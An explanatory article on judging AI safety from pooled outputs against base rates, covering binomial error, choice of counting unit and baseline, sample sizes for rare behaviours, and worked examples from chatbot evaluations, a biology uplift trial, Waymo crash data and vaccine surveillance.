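# Judging AI safety from pooled outputs and base rates

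## What does it mean to judge a pool of outputs against a base rate?

Developers and outside researchers test AI systems for harmful behaviour before and after release. In the simplest kind of test, an evaluator gives a prompt to a language model (a system that writes text in reply to text, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude), and a judge decides whether the reply is acceptable. The judge can be a person or, for large collections, a second model. In pooled evaluation, the evaluator pools many of these judged outputs, counts those that show the behaviour, and compares their share of the pool with a base rate, which is the rate at which the behaviour would occur even if the system did not have the problem under test.

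*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension, includes verdicts on both single outputs and a pool of them. After each reply from ChatGPT or Claude, the extension sends the conversation to another model, by default one from a different company. That model looks for concerns such as overconfidence or invented facts, and the extension underlines the passage at fault, which gives the user a verdict on one output. The pool was 3,171 replies that 45 people received in the first week. The judging model flagged 43.2% of them, and 94.5% of the flags were for low-severity concerns. Nobody can say whether 43.2% is too high without knowing how often the same model would flag replies from chatbots that work as they should.

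### An example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a company's AI system writes short computer programs, and 2% of them contain a security flaw through ordinary error. Estimating that rate is a separate problem, so we take it as given here. An evaluator suspects that something in the training of a new version has made it worse. She checks 1,000 of the new version's programs and finds a security flaw in 34.

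At the base rate, she should have found about 20 flawed programs, but the count varies by chance, just as 1,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads. If every program has the same 2% chance of a flaw, and a flaw in one doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another, the count follows the binomial distribution. Its mean is *np*, the number of outputs times the rate. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from the mean, is √(*np*(1−*p*)), which here is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Roughly two pools in three will have between 16 and 24 flawed programs.

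Her count of 34 is 14 more than the base rate predicts. That excess is 3.2 standard deviations, and luck alone would produce 34 or more in about one pool in 400.

She can also estimate the new version's own rate without using the base rate. The best single guess is 3.4%. She can put a 95% confidence interval around it, which is a range built by a method that captures the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions. The usual formula takes 1.96 standard errors on either side, where the standard error of a rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), and gives about 2.3% to 4.5%. The excess of 14 is therefore an estimate too, and the interval is compatible with anything from about 3 to about 25 extra flaws per thousand.

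This arithmetic is unreliable for small pools. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type below a few hundred data points, because they rest on an approximation that holds only for large samples. A pool large enough for one purpose can also be too small for another. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) applied the same standard-error formula to test sets of 10 to 500 questions and found that accuracy scores stabilized between 250 and 500. But for a flaw with a 2% base rate, 250 outputs would contain about five cases, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so only a very large excess would stand out.

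To act on a count, the evaluator needs a threshold. Suppose she holds back the release if she finds 30 or more flawed programs. A version no worse than the old one will still reach 30 by chance in about one pool in 50, which is a false alarm. A version whose true rate has risen to 3% will fall below 30 nearly half the time, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, while a bigger pool reduces both.

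The calculation assumes 1,000 independent draws. If she had instead set the system 50 tasks and collected 20 programs for each, a single task that invites the flaw could produce many flawed programs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard errors on two popular evaluations. Tripling the standard deviation in the example would bring it to about 13. The 34 flawed programs would then be barely one standard deviation above the expected 20, too small a gap to support the evaluator's case.

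### Detection, estimation, localisation

People who say that an evaluation "found a problem" may mean any of three things, and the example gives a different answer for each.

Detection means concluding that a pool contains more of the behaviour than the base rate can account for. The evaluator can conclude this if her draws are separate and her 2% figure is right. The conclusion is about the system as a whole, and it can justify a decision about the system, such as delaying its release or investigating its training.

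Estimating how common a behaviour is doesn't require a base rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such estimates at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and had a judge model label the results. They treated the number of replies labelled with each kind of misbehaviour as a binomial count, *K* out of *N*, and reported it per 100,000 replies. In real use of GPT-5.4, for example, the judge labelled 63.4 replies per 100,000 as harassment. Such a rate is useful for planning even if nobody can say whether it is higher than it should be. The evaluator has to know what to count, so Williams and colleagues also searched separately for kinds of misbehaviour that were not yet on their list.

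Localisation means identifying which outputs, prompts, users or steps the harmful behaviour occurs in. In the example, the evaluator has 34 flawed programs and can point to the faulty line in each, but she cannot tell from the count which flaws the new training caused. About 20 of the programs would have been flawed anyway, and a flaw caused by the training may look exactly like an ordinary slip. She cannot even be sure that the training caused 14 of the flaws, since this pool may contain 15 ordinary slips or 25. Other evidence sometimes separates the two groups, but in some cases nothing can.

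The same 3.4% can also arise in different ways. If 34 tasks out of 1,000 produce a flaw every time and the others never do, a second run would turn up the same 34 tasks, and the evaluator could study them. But if every task produces a flaw on 3.4% of attempts, a second run would turn up a different set of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes statistical models that distinguish such cases by separating the variation between questions from the variation within repeated answers to one question. In one example, a group of language models scored about 83% on average on two reasoning tasks. The models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong on word problems about small tables, but their results varied more from one attempt to the next on questions about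 the validity of arguments. An evaluator has to ask each question more than once to detect that difference.

### What counts as one case

A rate can change greatly depending on the unit counted. If one message in a 20-message conversation is harmful, the rate is 5% when counting messages and 100% when counting conversations.

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures for signs of distress among ChatGPT's users, both as a share of users and as a share of messages. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. A reader who saw only the figures for messages would think these two conditions five to seven times rarer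 than a reader who saw only the figures for users. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these are not quite comparable because the figure for messages includes implicit signs and the figure for users only explicit ones. All these figures describe what users wrote and don't measure how well ChatGPT answered.

*Safety Nudges* met the same difficulty, and its results can fairly be given as three rates that measure different things. Its judge flagged 43.2% of replies in the first week, and 64.4% of conversations contained at least one flagged reply. Many of the flags were for one concern that recurred from reply to reply, so the paper merged flags of the same type and severity that came within three replies of each other. This reduced 1,371 flags to 965 episodes, or 30.4 per 100 replies.

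A count can be compared with a base rate only if both use the same unit. If 2% of a system's messages are flawed through ordinary error, and the flaws occur independently, then about a third of its 20-message conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). An evaluator who compared that third with the 2% base rate for messages would wrongly conclude that something was wrong with the system.

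The unit can also be smaller than a message. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each step of that reasoning as harmful or not. On seven queries, two models received different safety labels for their final answers. On two of those seven, the model with the safer answer had the larger share of harmful steps, in one case 62.5% against 41.7%. Two queries are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that changing the unit can reverse a ranking. For agents, which carry out long series of actions with software tools, the natural unit is often the whole run.

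A rate also leaves out how many people it applies to, so total harm can grow even while harm per user falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that weekly users of conversational AI in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million by December 2025. The framework assumes that 0.15% of users have the kind of worrying conversation it tracks in a given week. At that rate, the number of people having one would have risen from about 51,000 to about 365,000 a week.

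### Why developers count at all

One reason is that language models answer partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at ordinary settings the same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and full compliance on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge classed each response as refusal, partial help or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one verdict. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the model complies with it. Even at temperature zero, where the models should have been almost deterministic, 5% to 12% of requests changed verdict, though some of that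 came from inconsistent judging. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones are thought to have, and larger models may well be more consistent.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability as the chance that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour when the model answers it once. For the copyright request, the model answered in full in three of 20 attempts, which gives an estimate of about 15%, averaged over Larsen's settings. A single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, so an evaluator has to sample many outputs to estimate the probability. Whole test scores vary randomly too. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, the scores of one model tested twice can differ by more than the published gap between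 two different models.

Volume is another reason. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives a figure of 2.6 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone in June 2025. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would show up in about one of every thousand test sets of 1,000 prompts, but at ChatGPT's volume it would occur about 2,600 times a day. A test set with no instances of a behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model never produces it.

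OpenAI therefore runs two kinds of test. It uses hand-picked difficult prompts to look for rare, severe failures, and replayed conversations to measure how often more ordinary failures occur. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the replay experiments could not be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Some harms hardly exist at the level of one output. An assistant does nothing wrong by drafting one difficult message to a user's partner, but drafting every such message for a user who has stopped deciding what to say may do that user real damage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and argue that single instances may seem innocuous while repeated ones compound. The most common severe pattern, in which a conversation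 risks leaving the user with distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not blame the models for the rise, because the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed over the same months. If so, the 2024 rate is no longer the right one to compare with.

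## Where does the base rate come from?

The source of the base rate determines what the comparison can show. In the example of the 1,000 programs, if the 2% came from retraining the new version without the suspect training data, the evaluator's 34 flawed programs would be evidence that the training did damage. If it came from the version her company already sells, the same 34 would be evidence that customers would be worse off after the upgrade. If it came from human programmers who tried the same tasks, they would be evidence that the system writes less secure code than people do. If it was the rate of security flaws in software generally, they would be evidence that the system's code is worse than most. If it was the company's own limit on flaws, they would be evidence only that the system broke the rule.

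Whichever she picks, the two rates have to come from similar tasks or people, count the same unit, use the same standard of judging and cover comparable periods. A mismatch in any of these can create a false excess or hide a real one.

### The same model without the suspected cause

To find out whether a particular factor raises the rate, the evaluator removes it and keeps everything else the same. For example, she can train a second copy of the model without the training data she suspects, or run the same prompts without a word she suspects. She controls the tasks, the unit and the timing, so she can match them exactly, and she can hide from the judge which copy wrote which program.

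It is hard to remove only the suspected cause. Suppose the suspect data also taught the model to write longer programs. A copy trained without that data would write shorter programs, which have fewer places for a flaw. The original model would then produce more flaws than the copy even if the data had no effect on how carefully it codes. In that case, it would be better to compare flaws per thousand lines.

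A base rate from a test like this is an estimate with its own random error, but the earlier calculation treated 2% as exact. If the 2% came from 20 flawed programs in a second pool of 1,000, the gap between the pools would be only 1.9 standard deviations instead of 3.2, and luck would produce a gap that large a few times in a hundred. With 10,000 programs in the comparison pool, the gap would be about 2.9 standard deviations. Enlarging the comparison pool further helps little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 programs under test.

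### The previous model

A company about to replace one model with another usually wants to know whether its users will be worse off. It can find out by comparing the new model's rate with that of the model already in use, which some developers also use to forecast the new model's rate. But the comparison can't show what caused a change in the rate, since a new version typically differs from the old one in many ways at once.

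OpenAI's October 2025 announcement shows how much the answer depends on matching the base rate to the case being judged. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress, and it reported three comparisons for conversations about severe mental-health symptoms. In real traffic, the update produced 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies than the version of GPT-5 released that August. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated judge found 92% of the new model's replies satisfactory, compared with 27% of its predecessor's, so the unsatisfactory share fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, found 39% fewer unsatisfactory replies. The figures differ because the conversations, judges and baseline models differ, so it would be misleading to quote any one of them as the overall improvement.

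A change of judge is easy to overlook when the two measurements are months apart. If the old judge caught 60% of harmful replies and its replacement catches 90%, the measured rate will rise by half for a model that hasn't changed. OpenAI warned that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools will evolve. Evaluators can correct for a new judge by keeping the old model's outputs and having the new judge label them again. Users can change too, which re-judging doesn't fix, so the evaluator also has to give both models the same conversations.

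### People working without the AI

When evaluators worry about what an AI system might help people do, the relevant base rate is how often similar people succeed without the system. A chatbot that gives correct advice on growing a virus adds little danger if a search engine would have helped the same person just as much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory on how much LLMs help novices. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse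 genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

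Random assignment made the two groups alike apart from chance differences. They worked in the same laboratory over the same weeks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The trial counted people rather than attempts, and each person could try a task as often as time allowed. Counting attempts could have given a different result, because people with language models succeeded at growing cells in fewer attempts.

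The researchers also had to decide what "without AI" meant. They blocked every language model they knew of for the internet group, including AI summaries on search pages, but left the rest of the web open. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If the comparison group had worked from textbooks alone, the evaluators might have credited the language models with help that came from videos. The opposite error occurs when the comparison group uses AI, which raises the base rate and hides an excess. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

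The trial's main weakness came from overestimating the base rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with language models to finish the core tasks. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because success was much rarer than planned, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of no difference, and other results in the trial suggest that the models may have helped. On growing cells, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard of significance. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated a typical benefit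 of about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results apply to novices using the models of mid-2025, and later models may help them more.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want such trials to become routine. They define harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, beyond what ordinary tools allow. They measure it as a ratio, *U* = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with the AI and H is the performance of people with web search and other common resources. A *U* of 1 means no uplift. They also ask for a condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether people add anything to the model's answer or only pass it on. For the biology trial, *U* is 0.79 on the main outcome.

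Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the usual priorities of a behavioural experiment because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give *U* ≥ 5 as an example of such an effect. If a study finds no significant difference, they want it to test whether the effect lies within limits chosen in advance. Despite its low numbers, the biology trial rules out a fivefold increase for those models and participants, because its interval ends at 2.62, but it does not rule out a doubling.

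The ratio *U* is hard to interpret when unaided people almost never succeed. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a *U* of 5, although the second adds a hundred times as many successful people. If nobody succeeds unaided, *U* becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating this as a warning that the AI has given people a wholly new capability. That warning could easily be false in a small trial. If 1% of people can do the task unaided, a comparison group of 76 will contain no successes nearly half the time (0.99⁷⁶ ≈ 0.47), and a single success in the AI-assisted group would then make *U* infinite.

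### Human drivers

In other cases the AI does the job instead of the person. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That distance allows a much more precise comparison than the biology trial allowed. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page the company keeps updated, gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%. These are the company's own calculations, but it bases them on public crash reports and publishes the data so others can check them.

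Waymo built the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis used, and left out freeways. It then weighted the rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars show a 90% reduction against the local benchmark, but would show a reduction of about 66% against the Phoenix one.

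Waymo also had to adjust for unreported crashes. American safety regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to police, whereas companies running driverless cars must report every one. Waymo therefore raised the human rate. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage to about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary by city. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries, and it had no data to adjust for the time of day.

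A fleet can appear to crash more often than average just because the two rates count different things. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. That comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company with a small fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Compared with the national rate of crashes, a fleet that drove like the average person would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

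An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached the same conclusion with a smaller margin. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Only 22% of 736 reported automated-vehicle crashes met that standard, according to Carrier Management (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. If the share was also 22% among Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every report would have given Waymo about 5.8 crashes per million miles, and its rate would have appeared more than 40% higher than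 that of human drivers.

That filter depends on the researchers' judgment of what a person would report, while the human figure depends on what people and police actually did. The two may match less well in some cities than in others. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, with a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the San Francisco result. If fewer minor crashes reach the police there, the human rate is too low and Waymo's advantage is understated.

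The base rate also depends on which human drivers are counted. The average for human drivers includes miles driven drunk, tired or in an old car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the stricter baseline made little difference. Waymo also wants to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

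Most other companies don't publish how many miles their driverless cars travel, because they don't have to. Without the mileage, we can't calculate a crash rate to compare with a base rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This can show that one type of crash makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but it can't show whether its cars crash more often overall, because doubling the rate of every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

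### Expected cases in the general population

When an AI system has hundreds of millions of users, almost everything that happens to people will happen to some of them shortly after they use it. Researchers who monitor vaccines have long had this problem. In a mass vaccination campaign, some people will fall ill or die soon after an injection for unrelated reasons. Researchers use observed-against-expected analysis to estimate how many such cases would occur by coincidence.

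*Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, 2009) set out the calculation as countries began to vaccinate against pandemic influenza. The expected number of cases is the number of vaccinated people multiplied by the background rate of the disease and by the risk window, the period after the injection in which doctors would suspect the vaccine. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that had become more frequent during an American vaccination campaign in 1976, occurs in one or two people per million each month. If 100 million Americans were vaccinated and doctors watched each for six weeks, that would make about 150 million person-months, and some 200 cases would appear even if the vaccine were harmless. Only a count clearly above that number would suggest that the vaccine was causing the disease.

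In 2006, Israeli authorities interrupted an influenza vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of vaccination, without first calculating how many deaths to expect by chance. The four were old or seriously ill, and later analysis found that patients like them die at a rate of more than one per thousand each week, so about 20 deaths within a day of vaccination would have been expected by chance. The calculation had to use the death rate of similar patients, because using the rate for healthy adults would have given a far lower estimate. The expected count includes all deaths, but doctors and relatives report only some of those that follow a vaccination. The observed count may therefore be incomplete, so the difference between four and 20 doesn't show that the vaccine prevented 16 deaths.

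Background rates vary enough that the choice of rate can decide the result. In the figures that Black and colleagues collected, the yearly rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome and similar disorders in Finland ranged from 0.18 per 100,000 among boys to 10.13 among men aged 65 and over. British men of that age had less than half the Finnish rate. The lowest rates came from a registry in Brazil that may have applied stricter criteria for a case. An analyst who took the expected number from such a registry and the observed number from unchecked hospital codes would be counting cases by two different standards, and would probably find an excess.

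### Psychosis among a billion chatbot users

The method applies to reports of people who become psychotic after long conversations with a chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7).

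If a chatbot has a billion users who fall ill at that rate, about 266,000 of them will develop a psychotic disorder each year, or roughly 5,100 a week, even if the chatbot doesn't affect their risk. Some will have discussed their delusions with it at length. Several hundred published accounts of such conversations therefore aren't enough, by number alone, to establish that chatbots cause psychosis.

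The same comparison can miss real harm. If chatbots caused 5,000 extra cases a year, the total would rise by less than 2%. The comparison would not detect that increase, because the confidence interval for the expected number runs from 220,000 to 317,000. Doctors who examined individual cases closely might still find signs of the harm.

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be 700,000 people in a billion. That is about 137 times the 5,100 new cases expected in a week, but the two figures measure different things. Jongsma and colleagues counted people falling ill for the first time. Someone who has been ill for ten years isn't one of this year's new cases but can appear in OpenAI's figure every week. OpenAI also counted possible signs in what people wrote, while the studies behind the 26.6 counted disorders that health services had recorded.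 OpenAI's figure can also include mania without psychosis, which isn't a psychotic disorder.

Detection errors can make the base rate too high or too low. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 healthy users would produce a rate of 0.07% even if no users were ill. But a person can be severely ill and write nothing to ChatGPT that shows it.

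The populations don't match either. Of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed, 79% came from Europe, and men had 1.44 times the risk of women. OpenAI published no breakdown of its figure by age, sex or country. The choice of medical records matters even more. Studies using whole-population registers found rates of some psychotic disorders nearly ten times those in studies that counted people arriving at a clinic, though that ratio was very uncertain. A fair expected number for ChatGPT's users could therefore be several times higher or lower than 266,000 a year.

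OpenAI's figures indicate that many people may need a careful reply from ChatGPT in a given week, and they could reveal a change over time if the company kept its method fixed. They can't show whether psychosis is more common among ChatGPT's users than among similar people who don't use it, or whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. An observed-against-expected analysis would need the number of users first diagnosed within a set period, and the rate of first diagnoses among people of the same ages, sexes and countries. Even an excess of cases among users wouldn't establish that ChatGPT caused them, because someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the extra hours talking to a chatbot.

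### Relative and absolute limits

All the comparisons so far compare an AI system with something that exists. A policy can instead set a fixed limit, such as security flaws in no more than 1% of programs. A fixed limit needs the same care over matching, because 1% means little until the policy also specifies the tasks, the unit and the judge. It also doesn't show whether a new version is worse than the old one. The evaluator's new version, with 34 flawed programs in 1,000, would pass a 5% limit even though it may be considerably worse than the old version. Both versions would fail a 1% limit, so the new version's failure would be no evidence that the new training did harm.

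The objection to a relative limit is that it accepts whatever level of harm people already tolerate. Streetsblog USA made this complaint about driverless cars in a headline calling the human standard "way too low". Driverless cars that crash slightly less often than the average driver could still kill a great many people. When the baseline is the previous model, a relative limit can even allow safety to decline steadily. If each new version may cause harm at a rate 10% higher than the last, the rate could nearly double after seven versions, even though every version passed.

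The objection to an absolute limit is that it may demand more than anyone achieves now and keep out a system that would reduce harm. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes involving a death or serious injury, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. A rule that allowed no such crashes would have stopped the cars after the first one and left the remaining journeys to human drivers.

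That argument is strong for driving because someone would make most of the journeys anyway. It is weaker when the AI lets people do something they could hardly do before. If almost no novice can produce a dangerous virus unaided, a limit of five times the unaided rate might permit very few successes, but even one could be a disaster, and the low unaided rate doesn't make it acceptable. A policy on that risk has to specify how many successes are acceptable in total. Even for driving, Waymo says that its comparison with human drivers shows a benefit but doesn't establish that the cars are "safe enough". It decides that through a separate review before release.

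An absolute limit can also be too strict for anyone to measure whether a model meets it. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated judge rated 91% of the updated model's replies satisfactory, up from 77%. That clearly improves on the baseline, but about one reply in eleven still falls short. When clinicians rated replies to distressed users, though, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. With that much disagreement, a model could hardly meet a limit of zero unacceptable replies by every clinician's judgment, however well it answered.

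## How many outputs are needed to see a rare behaviour?

A fixed limit is useful only if somebody can test enough outputs to check it. Suppose a company won't release a medical chatbot if it gives dangerous advice in at least one of every 10,000 replies, on average. An evaluator reads 1,000 replies and finds no dangerous advice. This is weak evidence that the chatbot is below the limit, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would produce 1,000 clean replies about 90% of the time.

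### What a clean pool rules out

If each reply independently has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, the probability that *n* replies are all clean is (1−*p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. When all *n* replies are clean, an evaluator using the usual 95% standard rules out any value of *p* that would produce a clean pool 5% of the time or less. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this rules out values of *p* for which *np* is at least about 3, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

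After 1,000 clean replies, the upper limit on the rate is three in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate the company cares about. The evaluator needs about 30,000 clean replies to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and stated it for groups of more than 30 patients. In smaller groups it somewhat overstates the upper limit. For example, after ten operations without an adverse event, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

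If one of the 30,000 replies is dangerous, the pool no longer rules out a rate of one in 10,000. The probability of finding at most one dangerous reply is about (1+*np*)e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74. An evaluator who wants to allow one dangerous reply therefore needs about 47,400 replies. The larger test is less likely to fail a good system. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 replies, a tenth of the limit, would fail the test of 30,000 about 26% of the time but the larger test only about 8% of the time.

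She has to choose between the two tests before she starts. If she reads 30,000 replies, finds one failure and only then decides to continue to 47,400, she gives the chatbot a second chance to pass. A chatbot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A clean pool of 1,000 replies shows that the rate is probably below 0.3%, but this is only an upper limit, and the rate could be far lower. Suppose a second chatbot gave five dangerous replies in 10,000, a rate of 0.05%. Comparing the first chatbot's upper limit with the second's observed rate would make the first look six times worse, although it produced no dangerous replies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this. It also warns that combining several upper limits makes the result increasingly pessimistic. If ten kinds of harm are all absent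 from the same 30,000 replies, each has an upper limit of one in 10,000, and adding these limits gives one in 1,000. But the limit for all ten together is still one in 10,000, because no reply showed any of them.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, similarly object that an upper limit chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. They recommend combining the count with whatever else is known about the risk. For a new AI system, very little else may be known, and a developer could easily substitute optimism for that knowledge.

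The *n* in the rule must be the number of independent outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four of the prompts the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If none had been, the rule would have given an upper limit of 0.9% with *n* = 328 and 0.18% with *n* = 1,640. The second limit would be too low, because five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

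### Detecting a change costs more

Now suppose the old chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 replies per 100,000 and the new one in 15. The evaluator doesn't know either rate, and samples *n* replies from each. To call the difference significant at the 5% level, she needs to observe a gap of at least 1.96 standard deviations between the two counts. If the expected gap were exactly that large, chance would push the observed gap below the line half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. Setting it at 2.80 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives

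*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)] / (*p*₂−*p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 10 and 15 per 100,000, the answer is about 785,000 replies from each chatbot. She would expect about 78 dangerous replies from the old one and 118 from the new one.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other rates.

| Rate | Clean outputs needed to rule it out | Outputs per model to detect a 50% rise | Outputs per model to detect a doubling |
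|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7,700 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 78,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 785,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.8 million | 2.4 million |

Seeing a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many outputs. The size of the change affects this number even more. To detect a rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000, the evaluator would need about 16 million outputs from each chatbot.

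The required number of replies is high partly because she has to estimate both rates. If she already knew the old rate exactly, perhaps from years of traffic, about 358,000 replies from the new chatbot would be enough to tell 15 from 10. If she wanted 95% power instead of 80%, the 785,000 would rise to about 1.3 million.

Real differences between models can be smaller than a 50% rise. In the traffic that Williams and colleagues studied at OpenAI, the judge labelled as harassment 56.0 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.2 and 63.4 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. An evaluator would need about 1.7 million replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

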